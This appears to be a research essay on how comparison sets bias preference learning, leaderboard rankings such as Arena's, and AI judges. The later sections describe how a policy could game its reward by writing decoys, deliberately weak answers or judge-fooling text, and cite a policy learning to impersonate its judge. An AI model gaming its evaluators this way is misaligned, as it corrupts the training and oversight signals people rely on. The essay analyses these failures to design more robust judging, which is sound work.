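With 100 type-2 messages the share falls to 13%, and with 1,000 it falls to 1.5%. Nobody's preferences have changed, and every annotator still sees one message of each type. The share here depends on how many equivalent messages the policy could write, not on which candidates are present.

Sequence likelihood calibration has the same flaw. It trains the policy to make the chosen message more likely than the rejected one by a set margin δ. Ignoring the penalty for moving away from the starting model, the loss in this example is lowest when each type-1 message is e^δ times as likely as each type-2 message. If δ = 1 and there are ten type-1 messages and 100 type-2 messages, type-1 messages get 21% of the probability.

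DPO avoids this problem because it rewards a message according to how much more likely the policy is to write it than the starting model was. If an idea has a thousand wordings, the starting model already gives each one a small probability, so the number of wordings cancels out.

Xu and colleagues expect inclusive learning and sequence likelihood calibration to favour long answers. An idea that takes a thousand words to express has far more equivalent wordings than one that takes ten, so the policy could favour the long answer even if most people prefer the short one. They don't test this prediction on a language model.

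### When the policy writes the next round's candidates

So far, the candidates have come from a fixed starting model. Developers may instead repeatedly sample new candidates from the latest policy and collect new choices among them. The following derivation extends Xu and colleagues' threshold to this case, which they do not analyse.

Take sets of four and a 60% majority. If the policy writes type 1 more than about 68% of the time, the threshold is above 60%, the new reward model favours type 2, and type 1's share falls. If the policy writes type 1 less often than that, the reward model favours type 1 and its share rises. For n = 4 the threshold simplifies to

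F(z) = (1 + z + z²) / (4 − 2z + 2z²)

Setting this equal to 0.6 gives 0.2z² − 2.2z + 1.4 = 0, so z ≈ 0.68. If updates are gradual, the policy settles at that value. The same calculation gives 80% for sets of three and 61% for sets of eight. With pairs, type 1 takes over completely.

A policy that always wrote type 1 would please 60% of people. The policy pleased 56% when it wrote type 1 in 80% of its answers, and one that writes it in 68% pleases 54%. Some developers might still prefer the mixture because it also serves the minority. But the set size determines the proportions, and a developer who wanted a mixture would have little reason to set them that way.

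The mix of types may not converge if the policy changes too much in each round. Suppose each round multiplies the odds of type 1 by e^(c(r_1 − r_2)). Near the balance point, the share of type 1 converges only if c is below about 3.6. Above that, each correction overshoots by more than the last. In Xu and colleagues' formula, c is N/β, which is 100 for 100 choices and a penalty weight of 1. With c that large, the policy would swing to writing almost only type 2. In the next round, most mixed sets would contain a single type-1 message, which would get all of the majority's votes, and the policy would swing back.

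Fitting the Plackett–Luce model to full rankings removes the balance point. With three candidates, type 1 gets the higher reward if its support is above (5 − z)/9, where z is its share of the candidates. This threshold falls as z rises, so a type that gains share needs less support to keep gaining. A type with 60% support always wins, but one with 47% support would also take over if it began with more than 77% of the candidates.

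*Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) already combines rankings with candidates from the policy. In simulation, an agent collects new recordings of its own behaviour, a vision-language model ranks recorded segments, and the researchers train a Plackett–Luce reward model on those rankings. With one judge applying one standard, there are no rival groups to split the vote, so the setup alone doesn't imply that either bias occurs.

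Training does not teach the policy to choose its candidates strategically in any of these cases, because no answer is rewarded for its effect on the next round's reward model. But a person who supplied candidates could exploit the error. When annotators pick only a favourite, that person could add more answers like the majority's favourite, which would split its support and raise the reward for the alternative.

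## Can a developer raise a model's rank by entering more models?

On public leaderboards, developers submit models and the public votes on them. A developer who enters more models can gain in three ways. The new entries may shape the comparison set so that a rival's score falls relative to that of the developer's main model. They may also give the developer more chances at a lucky score. Or the developer may test many variants in private and publish only the best one.

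### From anonymous votes to one ranking

The best-known of these leaderboards is Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and LMArena. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one, after which the site reveals the names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast while the models are anonymous count towards the ranking. Arena fits a Bradley–Terry model to these votes to estimate each model's strength, rescales the estimates to look like Elo ratings and sorts the models by score. This method can rank two models that have never been compared directly, as long as a chain of comparisons with other models connects them.

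A model's score depends on how it does against the whole field, as it does in the Borda count, an old voting rule. Each voter ranks all the candidates, and a candidate gets one point for every candidate ranked below it. Dividing a candidate's total points by the number of voters times the number of opponents gives its average chance of beating another candidate.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that a Bradley–Terry fit implicitly follows this rule. They study votes that depend on something missing from the fitted model's inputs, such as who is voting. The fit still gives each candidate a single score, and these scores rank the candidates in the same order as their Borda counts. The proof assumes unlimited votes and an equal chance of comparing any two candidates.

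Hays, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, give a short proof for a finite number of votes, again with every pair meeting equally often. At the best fit, the win rates that the model predicts for candidate i must add up to its actual win rates:

W_i = Σ_{j≠i} 1 / (1 + e^(s_j − s_i))

Here W_i is the sum of candidate i's actual win rates against all the others, and s_i is its fitted score. A candidate with a higher score has a higher predicted chance of beating every opponent, so its right-hand side is larger. The scores therefore rank the candidates in the same order as their total win rates, which is the Borda order.

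Arena doesn't pair models equally often. LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* describes a correction that gives less weight to votes from more frequent matchups. This brings the fit closer to the Borda count and stops a model from gaining influence because the site shows it more often. However, an added model still becomes one more opponent in every other model's total.

### How a third model reverses the other two

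Suppose 45 voters prefer model A to model B and 55 prefer B to A, so B leads. Someone then enters model C, which every voter places just below A. The 45 voters now rank the models A, C, B, and the other 55 rank them B, A, C.

| Voters | Points for A | Points for B | Points for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 who rank A, C, B | 90 | 0 | 45 |
| 55 who rank B, A, C | 55 | 110 | 0 |
| Total | 145 | 110 | 45 |

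Adding C moves A ahead of B, although no voter has changed their mind about A and B. Everyone prefers A to C, but only 55 voters prefer B to C, so A gains more wins from C's entry than B does. Before C entered, a Bradley–Terry model put B 35 Elo points ahead of A. Fitted to all three pairs, the model puts A 92 points ahead and predicts that A would beat B 63% of the time, but the true figure is 45%.

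Adding more copies of C lets a less popular model win. If a share p of voters prefers A to B, A overtakes B once the number of copies exceeds (1 − 2p)/p. With 25% support, A needs three copies, and with 10% it needs nine.

The reversal comes from pooling votes from people with different tastes. If every vote followed one shared set of Bradley–Terry strengths, adding C could reverse the order of A and B only through sampling noise.

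Social choice theorists call this tactic strategic nomination. Kiribati uses the Borda count in some elections, and the political scientist Benjamin Reilly documented the tactic there.

### Ten copies in a public set of votes

In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) tested strategic nomination on a public set of just over 100,000 Arena votes covering 55 models. For each target model, they searched the others for the one whose copies would help the target most. They added as many as ten copies of that model, assumed that each would perform exactly like the original, and refitted the scores.

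The largest gain from added copies alone was 15 places, for a model that rose from 19th to 4th. Most gains were between one and seven places, with an average of 2.7. A model was easier to move if several others had scores slightly above its own. Dishonest votes and a skewed choice of prompts also moved models in these tests, and combining skewed prompts with added copies raised one model by 45 places.

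Ten copies of one model can outweigh a modest gap in quality between two others. Suppose B's average win rate against the other 54 models is half a percentage point higher than A's. B's total lead over those opponents is 54 × 0.005 = 0.27. Adding ten copies of a third model puts A ahead if A's win rate against that model is more than 2.7 percentage points higher than B's.

A difference of that size could easily be luck. The dataset averages about 67 votes per pair, so the standard error of a single pair's win rate is about six percentage points. Because the experiment treats each copy as performing like the original, a lucky result against the original counts again with every copy. The search for the most helpful model also favours lucky results. A real copy would collect fresh votes, so part of the advantage could disappear. The 15-place gain is better read as what someone could achieve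 with this dataset in hindsight than as a forecast for a live leaderboard.

Fleisig and colleagues also looked for the effect among the models already present. They removed one family of models at a time, such as all the Claude models, and compared the order of the remaining models with their order in the full fit. Including a family moved some models up or down by one to four places. Claude models had the strongest effect, probably because one of them was in 14,000 comparisons, more than any other model. Some models ranked higher because of others in their own family, as when the other Claude models moved Claude 3 Sonnet up two places.

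Removing a model family also removes many votes, which could reorder the remaining models by chance. As a control, the researchers removed the same number of votes at random. The loss of votes explained some of the movement, but the boosts from the ChatGPT, Llama and Command-R families were larger than random removals could produce.

The same test was repeated with single models. For 38% of models, including or removing the model produced a larger boost than any of five random removals. Five trials are a weak control, because a removal with no special effect would still beat all five up to one time in six. The control also applies only to removals, so it doesn't show how much of the gain from ten copies was luck.

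The researchers ran the experiment entirely offline because, for ethical reasons, they chose not to try to change models' ranks on the live site. Arena's main text leaderboard has more than five million votes, about fifty times as many as the experiment's dataset. The live site also has around 300 models, so matching the experiment's proportion of copies would take about 55 copies instead of ten.

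Fleisig and colleagues found that the attack became slightly easier as the dataset grew, as long as the number of votes for each copy grew with it. But they made their larger datasets by resampling the original votes, so the test can't show how well the attack would work on a leaderboard with more models and more varied voters. They expect their results to apply best to smaller leaderboards with around 100,000 votes, such as those for code and search.

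### A clone as a second draw

Entering a clone can help a developer even when voters all agree on the models' strengths. Hays and colleagues assume that every vote follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly, so the ranking method is correct and errors come only from the limited number of votes. A developer gains if one of its models comes first on a leaderboard it cares about, such as the one for open-weight models.

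A clone has two effects. It receives its own votes and therefore its own noisy score, which gives the developer a second chance at a high score. Hays and colleagues call this the "lottery ticket" effect. The "new competitor" effect is the change in every model's fitted score when a new opponent is added, and it can help or hurt the developer.

Entering a clone helps most when there are few votes, because quadrupling the votes halves the standard deviation of each score and therefore halves the gain. The better of two equally noisy scores is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the model's true score, and the best of six is 1.27 above, so each further clone adds less.

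The effect on other models is small. With m models and s votes for each pair, adding one model changes any original model's probability of having the highest score among the original m by at most

C/√m + C_m/√s

where C is a constant and C_m depends only on the number of models. Here the newcomer disturbs the others only through noise. In the example with A, B and C it reverses two models because voters disagree, and more votes would only make the reversal more certain.

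The main theorem gives conditions under which entering an extra copy of a model helps its developer. On leaderboards that matter to the developer, the model must have a chance of coming first, and there must also be a chance that none of the developer's models does. If both probabilities stay above some fixed positive level, however small, then with enough models and enough votes per pair, the extra chance of coming first outweighs any harm from adding a competitor. Cloning a model gains nothing if it has no chance of coming first or is already certain to.

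In the simplest case, ten developers each enter one equally good model, and each has a 10% chance of coming first. If one developer instead enters five copies of its model, there are 14 entries and its chance rises to 5/14, or about 36%.

To estimate realistic gains, Hays and colleagues took the scores on Arena's largest leaderboards on 1 January 2026 and treated them as the models' true strengths. They simulated votes based on each leaderboard's average number of votes per pair of models. They then added one to five clones of each model in turn and recorded the best rank among the copies.

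A single clone moved some models up by seven places or more. The largest gains came on the Expert, Coding and Multiturn leaderboards, which each had fewer than 30 votes per pair and where some models rose by about eight places on average. Gains were much smaller on the Text leaderboard, which had more votes per pair. Models at the very top or bottom hardly moved on any leaderboard, partly because fewer models there have nearly equal scores. A model that never falls below third place also can't gain more than two places.

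Where scores are close, a small gain in score can raise a model's rank. When Hays and colleagues wrote, the top model beat the 20th in 58% of comparisons, which corresponds to a gap of 56 Elo points, or about three points per place.

These simulations favour Arena's method by assuming that it describes voters correctly. They also give each pair of models the same number of votes, whereas Arena samples some pairs more than others. The results show what clones could gain from noise, but they aren't evidence that any developer has entered clones for this purpose.

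### Testing in private and publishing the best

Developers can also get scores for several models without keeping the low ones public. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) collected battles from Arena between January and March 2025 and tried to identify the anonymous models in them. They found 27 private variants from Meta, all tested in the month before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Including Arena's vision leaderboard, Meta had 43. They found none from academic laboratories.

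To measure the benefit, they entered two pairs of their own models. The first pair was two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a small model from Cohere. The second was two different checkpoints, or saved versions, of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both of which had been candidates for release. The table shows Arena's score for each entry, with margins of error.

| Pair entered | Higher score | Lower score | Models ranked in between |
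|---|---|---|---|
| Identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B | 1069 (±19/23) | 1052 (±21/22) | 4 |
| Different versions of Aya-Vision-32B | 1097 (±29/25) | 1059 (±18/23) | 9 |

The 17-point gap between the identical copies is ordinary noise. If the margins are 95% intervals, two identical models would differ by at least that much about 27% of the time. The gap still matters, because a developer who published only the higher-scoring copy would rank several places higher with the same model.

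The intervals of the two different versions overlap too, but equally good models would differ by 38 points or more only about 3% of the time, so some of the 38-point gap is probably a real difference in how much voters liked the two versions. The 3% may be too low, because Singh and colleagues describe the scores as the "extreme ends" of those the two models obtained.

They also simulated a developer that tests many variants with an average score of 1200 and keeps the best. They report a gain of about 50 points from 20 variants in one passage and about 100 points from ten in another. In another simulation, a weaker family of models outranks a stronger one because the weaker family's developer chose the best of several variants while the stronger family's developer entered only one.

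Developers get data as well as scores from private variants. When Singh and colleagues ran three variants instead of one, the share of prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. They also found that training on Arena data raised a model's win rate on ArenaHard, an automatic benchmark built from Arena prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%. A developer with more entries could therefore improve its model for Arena's voters. This would be a real gain on that leaderboard, even if it didn't carry over to other uses.

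### How much of the gain is luck?

Arena replied that the simulated gains depend on the researchers' assumption about how much variants differ, which has no basis in Arena's data. It estimated the boost at about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes. It also said that identical copies with overlapping intervals show only the expected noise, and that the bias fades as new users vote.

Separating luck from real differences between variants makes the two sides' numbers easier to reconcile. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a score has a standard deviation of about six points from noise alone. The best of 50 identical variants would then look about 14 points better than it is, which is close to Arena's figure. A gain of 50 points from 20 variants requires a standard deviation of about 27 points, which is more than noise can produce with thousands of votes. Most of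 such a gain would therefore have to come from real differences between the variants.

With fewer votes, luck matters more. At 1,000 votes, the random error in a score has a standard deviation of about 11 points, roughly what the Aya margins imply. The best of 27 identical variants would then score about 22 points too high. If the variants' true scores also varied by 11 points, the best would score about 31 points above average, and half of that lead would come from true differences between the variants.

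Arena argues that helping developers find their best models is good. That is fair for the half of the gain that comes from a better model, since users get that model. The half that comes from luck gives users nothing and pushes other developers' models down the ranking.

Singh and colleagues also say that Arena let a few preferred companies test many variants without telling the rest. Arena says that any provider may test many variants if capacity allows, that it published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024, and that it helped Cohere test nine models in early 2025. Both sides have an interest in the outcome, since many of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and Arena sells evaluations to model developers.

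Neither side has shown how much any particular published score benefited. Singh and colleagues point out that Google took first place on 14 November 2024, lost it to OpenAI on 20 November and regained it with a new version a day later. They think this would be unlikely unless the companies were testing several variants at once, but these dates don't show how the companies chose among them.

Llama 4 raised a separate problem because Meta's leaderboard entry was a version customised to appeal to voters, not the model the public could download. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have made this clearer and that Arena would update its own policies. New votes on the customised version would not have exposed the difference, because voters may really have liked that version.

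### Telling the three routes apart

Two checks can show why a model ranks high when its developer has entered several others. One is to remove the developer's other entries and refit the scores using the existing votes. The other is to keep every entry and collect new votes.

| Source of the advantage | After removing the other entries | After collecting fresh votes |
|---|---|---|
| The extra entries lowered rivals' relative scores | Disappears | Remains |
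| Public clones gave the developer extra draws | Remains | Shrinks |
| The developer published the best private variant | Remains | Lucky part shrinks, real part remains |

An advantage comes from shaping the comparison set only if it disappears in the first check. The check needs the random-removal control that Fleisig and colleagues used, because discarding votes can reorder models by chance.

New votes correct the bias from private selection better than the bias from public clones. A developer picks a private variant once, so a score based only on votes cast after that choice is unbiased. Public clones stay on the leaderboard, and whichever one is ahead on a given day sets the developer's standing. More votes reduce the noise in each clone's score, but the developer still benefits from being judged by the highest of several noisy scores.

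Mixing old and new votes removes only part of the bias. If a variant's first 3,000 votes inflated its score by 11 points, adding 2,000 new ones would still leave it inflated by about 6.6 points. Discarding the old votes would remove the bias entirely, but the score would be noisier at first.

### What Arena's rules allow

In late October 2026, the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* still let developers test several variants before release, "subject to our system's constraints", with no fixed limit. Each variant gets its own anonymous label, and Arena normally collects at least 1,000 votes before sharing the result privately with the developer. The developer can also withdraw a variant during testing. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every private result permanently and to cap the number of variants, suggesting a limit of three at a time.

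If the developer later releases a model it tested this way, Arena marks the score as preliminary until "enough fresh votes" arrive. The rules don't define "enough". In its 2025 reply, Arena had proposed 2,000 fresh votes for models whose developers tested more than ten variants in parallel.

The terms are stricter for public models. Once Arena starts testing one, the developer can't stop the test or withhold the score. Arena addresses the Llama 4 problem by requiring a developer that wants a score before the official release to confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the entry.

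The rules may also hinder strategic nomination. They restrict the leaderboard to "first-party foundation models" that are generally available worldwide, a condition missing from the April 2026 version of Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*. The most useful model to copy will often be another company's, and this condition should make such a copy harder to list. A developer could still release several similar models of its own, since the rules don't limit how many it can list.

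Arena states that its reweighting keeps scores unbiased however often it samples each model. Reweighting corrects for uneven sampling, but it can't stop a third model from reversing the order of two others. The reversal in the example with A, B and C happens even though every pair counts equally.

Arena now gives each model a unique raw rank, which sorts the table, and a rank spread, which is the range of places that the confidence intervals allow. Readers can see from the spreads when two clones are statistically indistinguishable, but not if they look only at which model is first. A developer that enters both clones still has two chances at first place.

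A developer can have an innocent reason for having several entries. In October 2026, Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* listed claude-opus-5.5-max and claude-opus-5.5-high, two effort settings of one Anthropic model, under separate names. Users may want to compare the settings, which can differ in quality and cost. But if voters can barely tell the two apart, the developer gets almost the same extra draw as from a clone.

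## How can outputs be judged so that shaping the set does not pay?

A policy gains by shaping the comparison set only if changing one candidate can change another's score. Developers can prevent this by controlling what the judge reads alongside each output. But comparisons also give the judge useful information, so removing them entirely may make its judgments of quality less accurate.

### The independence result

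Suppose a policy writes outputs y_1 to y_n for one prompt, and the judge gives y_i the score f(y_i, R). R stands for everything else that affects the score, meaning any comparison answers and the judge's own random variation. Suppose also that R comes from a fixed distribution that doesn't depend on anything the policy does. Define F(y) as the average score of y over all draws of R:

F(y) = E[f(y, R)]

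Then, whatever the other outputs are,

E[score of y_i | y_1, …, y_n] = F(y_i)

This holds because R is independent of the outputs, so knowing them doesn't change its distribution. The only output in f(y_i, R) is y_i. Averaging over R therefore gives F(y_i), so adding or replacing other outputs cannot change the result.

In the earlier example, replacing one of three good answers with a decoy raised the other two from 6 to 7. If the judge reads each answer alone, those two stay at 6 and the decoy scores 2. The best score doesn't change and the total falls from 18 to 14, so the decoy doesn't help under either reward.

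The policy can still exploit errors in F. If the judge gives a higher F to answers with invented citations, training will reinforce those answers. Kenton and colleagues' single-solution judge met the condition, but the policy still learned to impersonate it.

The result also covers only expected scores. A developer who enters more candidates and keeps the highest noisy score is still more likely to get a high score by chance. If the developer converts the scores into shares of a total, the other candidates affect the reward again because their scores change the total.

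### Which designs meet the condition

The table applies the condition to six designs.

| Design | Is an output's expected score independent of its siblings? | What can still pay |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise scoring | Yes | Text that fools the judge |
| One fixed reference response | Yes | Text that fools the judge, or exploits that reference's weaknesses |
| References drawn from an outside pool | Yes | Text that fools the judge, or exploits weaknesses common in the pool |
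| Constant-sum verdicts among siblings, with own-output credit | No | Making siblings look worse |
| Removing duplicates and dominated candidates first | No | Decoys that pass the filter |
| Showing a random selection of siblings | No, if the policy wrote them all | Writing decoys more often |

Pointwise scoring keeps verdicts independent of the comparison set only if the judge scores each answer in a separate conversation. Liu and He's decoy had a clearer effect on GPT-4o when the conversation included its earlier ratings. Scoring answers one after another in the same conversation is therefore closer to listwise judging.

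F(y) is the probability that y beats a fixed reference r or, with an outside pool, the average probability that y beats a reference from the pool. An answer containing a warning about "the other response" can still score well under both designs, because F includes the warning's effect on the judge. Such text may even work better when the judge reads the answers side by side, as Tripathi and colleagues' restyled answers suggest.

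Constant-sum verdicts among siblings don't meet the condition, although own-output credit still discourages decoys.

Filtering out dominated candidates removes the kind of decoy behind the classic attraction effect. But *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value* (Howes, Warren and colleagues, 2016) describes a follow-up to the original experiment in which a decoy worked although neither option strictly dominated it. A policy can also get past a duplicate filter by paraphrasing just enough to pass its threshold. Jev's odds also shifted when the added label was neither a duplicate nor a plausible answer.

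The filter has to remove dominated answers before the judge reads the candidates. Howes and colleagues discuss an experiment by Soltani and colleagues in which people saw three gambles for eight seconds before one disappeared. People chose a remaining gamble less often when the missing one had been better than it. Telling a judge to ignore dominated answers it has already read may therefore not remove their influence. Valkanova and Yordanov's warnings to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 didn't reliably remove it.

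Shuffling makes it harder to place a decoy beside a particular answer, but the policy still controls how common decoys are. Suppose one of eight outputs is a decoy, and the judge reads each output alongside two of the other seven, chosen at random. Each good answer then has a 29% chance of appearing with the decoy. If the policy writes two decoys, the chance of appearing with at least one rises to 52%.

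Shuffling helps even less if the developer rewards the best score in the set. With one decoy and a separate draw for each of the seven good answers, at least one good answer appears beside the decoy about 91% of the time. Comparing answers with outside references instead of their siblings removes the effect.

### What a reference costs

Comparing every output with a fixed reference is already common in benchmarks, where the reference model is called an anchor. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the choice of anchor matters. Five open-weight judges compared the answers of every pair of 22 models on each of the 750 prompts in Arena-Hard-v2.0, producing 866,250 verdicts.

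For each anchor, they ranked the models using only the comparisons with that anchor, then compared this ranking with the one from all pairs and with Arena's ranking from human votes. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The table shows some of the results with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. A verdict pair is informative if two competing models get different verdicts against the anchor on the same prompt.

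| Anchor | Agreement with all-pairs ranking | Agreement with human ranking | Informative verdict pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.957 | 0.514 | 57.8% |
| o3 Mini | 0.948 | 0.486 | 61.1% |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.844 | 0.571 | 57.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.827 | 0.448 | 50.9% |
| o3 | 0.818 | 0.324 | 45.5% |

With 22 models there are 231 pairs, so an agreement of 0.957 means about five pairs are in the wrong order, and 0.818 means about 21. The worst anchor, o3, was the strongest model in the set. Weak models such as Llama 4 Maverick also made poor anchors, and models of middling strength generally did best.

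Qwen3 235B is an exception. Its ranking agreed poorly with the all-pairs ranking but agreed with human votes better than the all-pairs ranking did (0.571 against 0.495), so matching a judge's full tournament is not the same as matching people's preferences.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that the choice of anchor matters about as much as the choice of judge. Replacing the worst anchor with the best raised agreement with the human ranking by 0.181 to 0.305 across the five judges. When all pairs were compared, replacing the worst judge with the best raised it by 0.181.

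The comparison is slightly unfair because the gap between best and worst tends to be wider among 22 anchors than among five judges. The standard deviation of agreement with the human ranking, which doesn't have this problem, is 0.04 to 0.07 across anchors and about 0.07 across judges. This still supports the conclusion that the choices of anchor and judge both matter.

### Why an unbeatable reference gives no signal

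On about 500 of the 750 prompts, o3 beat all the other models. If two models both lose to the anchor, or both beat it, the verdicts don't show which of them is better.

This makes benchmarks with anchors less sensitive than their size suggests. Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculate that a one-sided test needs 617 informative prompts to have an 80% chance of detecting that one model does better than another on 55% of them. Getting that many requires about 1,012 prompts with their most informative anchor and about 1,372 with o3, but the benchmark has only 750. Using the size of each win as well as its direction reduces the requirement for an average anchor from 1,143 prompts to 930, which is still more than 750.

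The same problem can stall training. Suppose a policy writes eight outputs, each gets a win or a loss against the reference, and training subtracts the group mean. If all eight get the same verdict, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. This happens in fewer than 1% of groups when the chance of winning each comparison is 50%, in 43% when it is 90%, and in 92% when it is 99%.

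Don-Yehiya and colleagues advise developers to avoid anchors where they can. With three models or fewer, comparing every pair takes no more verdicts than using an outside anchor. Developers can compare a new method directly with its natural baseline, if it has one. A leaderboard that needs an anchor should use a mid-ranked model and report how informative it was. A trial on only ten prompts consistently identified the strongest and weakest models as poor anchors.

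They also warn that an anchor suits only a particular group of models. As a policy improves, the developer has to find stronger references to keep the verdicts informative. If the developer takes these from the policy's latest outputs, the policy can again influence what it is compared against. Selection over several rounds could then favour a policy that writes weak answers now so that it faces easier references later.

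Freezing the references during each round keeps the policy from influencing them within that round. To prevent this across rounds too, the developer can decide in advance which outputs from other models to use as references in each round. If the developer instead chose them based on the policy's current win rate, the policy could again get easier references by losing. Scores from different rounds are comparable only if the developer also tests each version of the policy against the same set of references.

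Pointwise scoring doesn't require choosing a reference, but Don-Yehiya and colleagues note that it may distinguish similar models less well and be less robust to changes in the judge or prompt. Removing the other options can also reduce accuracy, as it did for Jev.

### When a comparison answer helps the judge

A well-chosen comparison can help the judge see what an answer lacks. Eshuijs, Chaudhury and colleagues (2025), in *But what is your honest answer?*, tested this on manipulative answers with a method called JUSSA. Their questions led to answers with problems such as false claims of expertise and invented scarcity. A small model, Gemma-2-2b-it, answered each question once normally and once under instructions to manipulate.

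To get an honest answer for comparison, the researchers added a steering vector to the model's internal activations while it wrote. This vector is a fixed pattern of numbers, optimised on one example to make an honest answer more likely. The judge then read the original answer beside the steered one and scored the original for manipulation from 0 to 10.

Eshuijs and colleagues measured accuracy as the probability that a manipulative answer gets a higher manipulation score than an ordinary one, where 0.5 is chance. Averaged over nine kinds of manipulation, the honest alternative raised this from 0.893 to 0.946 for GPT-4.1 and from 0.859 to 0.929 for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The table compares GPT-4.1 with its smallest version on all kinds of manipulation pooled together and on a separate test of flattery about poems.

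| Judge | Manipulation, alone → with honest alternative | Flattery, alone → with honest alternative |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.813 → 0.730 | 0.709 → 0.848 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.846 → 0.911 | 0.957 → 0.907 |

The alternative helped when the judge made mistakes without it and was capable of using it. On the poems, GPT-4.1 misranked only 14 of 300 pairs without the alternative, so there were few errors to correct. On manipulation, the nano model had room to improve, but the alternative made it much worse on pairs that it had ranked correctly without it.

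Accuracy also depended on how the comparison sample was produced. With GPT-4.1 judging manipulation, an ordinary second sample from the same model lowered accuracy from 0.846 to 0.778. A sample from the model when asked to be honest raised it to 0.876, and one from the steered model raised it to 0.911. A judge comparing two siblings sees an ordinary second sample, and if both are manipulative, the comparison may make manipulation look normal.

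The steered answers may also have differed in style. For example, steering made the model identify itself as an AI more often, so the judge could have responded to such phrases as well as to the greater honesty. Because the alternatives come from the model under test, they would change if a developer used JUSSA to train that model. Generating them with a frozen copy would meet the independence condition.

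### Why a sensible judge might use the context

Context effects can arise even when a judge reasons well from limited information. Howes and colleagues analyse a choice between an 83% chance of $12 and a 67% chance of $15. The gambles are worth $9.96 and $10.05 on average, too close for most people to tell apart by rough mental arithmetic. A decoy offering a 78% chance of $10 is plainly worse than the $12 gamble in both odds and prize, but it has better odds than the $15 gamble.

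Their model chooser has two imperfect sources of information: a noisy estimate of each gamble's value and a set of simple comparisons, such as which prize is larger. It combines them to choose the gamble with the highest expected value. In simulations, this chooser showed attraction, compromise and similarity effects, and it earned more than one that used only the noisy estimates. When the estimates had no noise, adding a decoy caused no preference reversals.

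A short proof shows why the third option carries information. Suppose A, B and D have values drawn independently from the same distribution, with no ties. Before any comparison, B is better than A with probability 1/2. Now the chooser learns that B is better than D. Three of the six equally likely orderings remain:

B > A > D, B > D > A, A > B > D

B is better than A in two of the three, so the probability rises to 2/3. A judge that can't separate A from B should therefore prefer B.

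Natenzon (2016), in *Preference reversal or limited sampling?*, applies similar reasoning to data from an experiment in which Lea and Ryan played recorded male calls to female túngara frogs. Given two calls, 63% of females chose B and 37% chose A. When the researchers added an inferior call, C, A's share rose to 55% and B's fell to 28%.

In Natenzon's model, the Bayesian probit, a chooser receives noisy signals about every option and combines them with a prior belief that the options come from the same population. When two options are similar, their errors are correlated and largely cancel in a comparison. The probability of choosing i over j is

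Φ( √p (μ_i − μ_j) / √(2(1 − σ_ij)) )

Here Φ is the standard normal distribution function, μ is an option's value, p is the precision of the signals and σ_ij is the correlation between the errors. A correlation near 1 makes even a small difference in value easy to detect. The fitted correlation was 0.95 between A and C but zero between B and C. Females could therefore tell that A was better than C, which raised their estimate of A, but they learned little about B from this.

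The model also predicted the result of a test that Natenzon had left out when fitting it. Females heard all three calls but could choose only A or B, and 61% chose A, exactly as the model predicted. An ordinary probit model predicted 46%. Natenzon (2019) argues more generally in *Random Choice and Learning* that such a model can recover stable preferences from choices that depend on context.

*Learning What to Want* disputes the view that context merely reveals stable values. It argues that if this were so, people who faced the same options again would no longer show the context effect. Experiments that produce the effect repeatedly therefore suggest that the values themselves depend on context. This test is less useful for a language-model judge that doesn't remember earlier comparisons, because such a judge would show the effect repeatedly whether or not its values were stable.

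If noisy impressions cause the effect, it should matter most when two answers are close. Farmer, Warren and colleagues (2016) found this in people in *The Effect of Expected Value on Attraction Effect Preference Reversals*, where the attraction effect persisted when one option was worth more than the other but disappeared when the difference was large. If the same holds for AI judges, decoys should mostly decide near-ties, which are common among answers from the same policy.

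### When an interested party chooses the set

Howes and colleagues' proof assumes that D is a random draw. Suppose instead that someone who wants B to win makes D by damaging a copy of B. B is then certain to beat D, whether or not B is better than A. B's win over D therefore gives no information about how B compares with A, and the probability that B is better than A should stay at 1/2. A judge that raises it to 2/3 makes a mistake that the person who added D can exploit.

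A careful judge could discount the comparison if it knew how often this happens. If a fraction q of third candidates are damaged copies of B and the rest are random draws, the correct probability is

P(B > A | B > D) = (2 + q) / (3(1 + q))

This is 61% when q is 20% and 56% when q is 50%. But a policy can change q during training, so a discount that was correct at the start may later be too small.

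In the frog data, for example, Natenzon's fitted values put B well above A, so adding C led more females to choose A, the worse call. The inference may help frogs choose well among males they meet by chance, but Lea and Ryan designed C as a decoy.

Sellers also choose what buyers compare. *Contextual Inference in Markets* (Kamenica, 2008) models buyers who learn about products from the range on offer. A passage quoted on the blog Overcoming Bias describes buyers who know that their tastes are average but don't know which product suits them. If they see the whole range, they can sensibly choose the middle option. A seller who knows this may add an expensive product that loses money but increases demand for the others. Kamenica calls such products "premium loss leaders".

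A judge may use the range of answers to estimate how hard a prompt is. If several answers are poor, it may infer that the prompt is difficult and give more credit to a decent one. This is reasonable when the policy is trying to answer well every time. But a policy rewarded for its best score could write poor answers to make a prompt look difficult, often giving up only one honest attempt to do so.

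*Optimal Product Line Design When Consumers Exhibit Choice Set-Dependent Preferences* treats the way products affect each other's appeal as part of a firm's design problem. A firm that sells the whole range closely resembles a policy that writes every candidate, because both can benefit from including a weak item that makes another look better.

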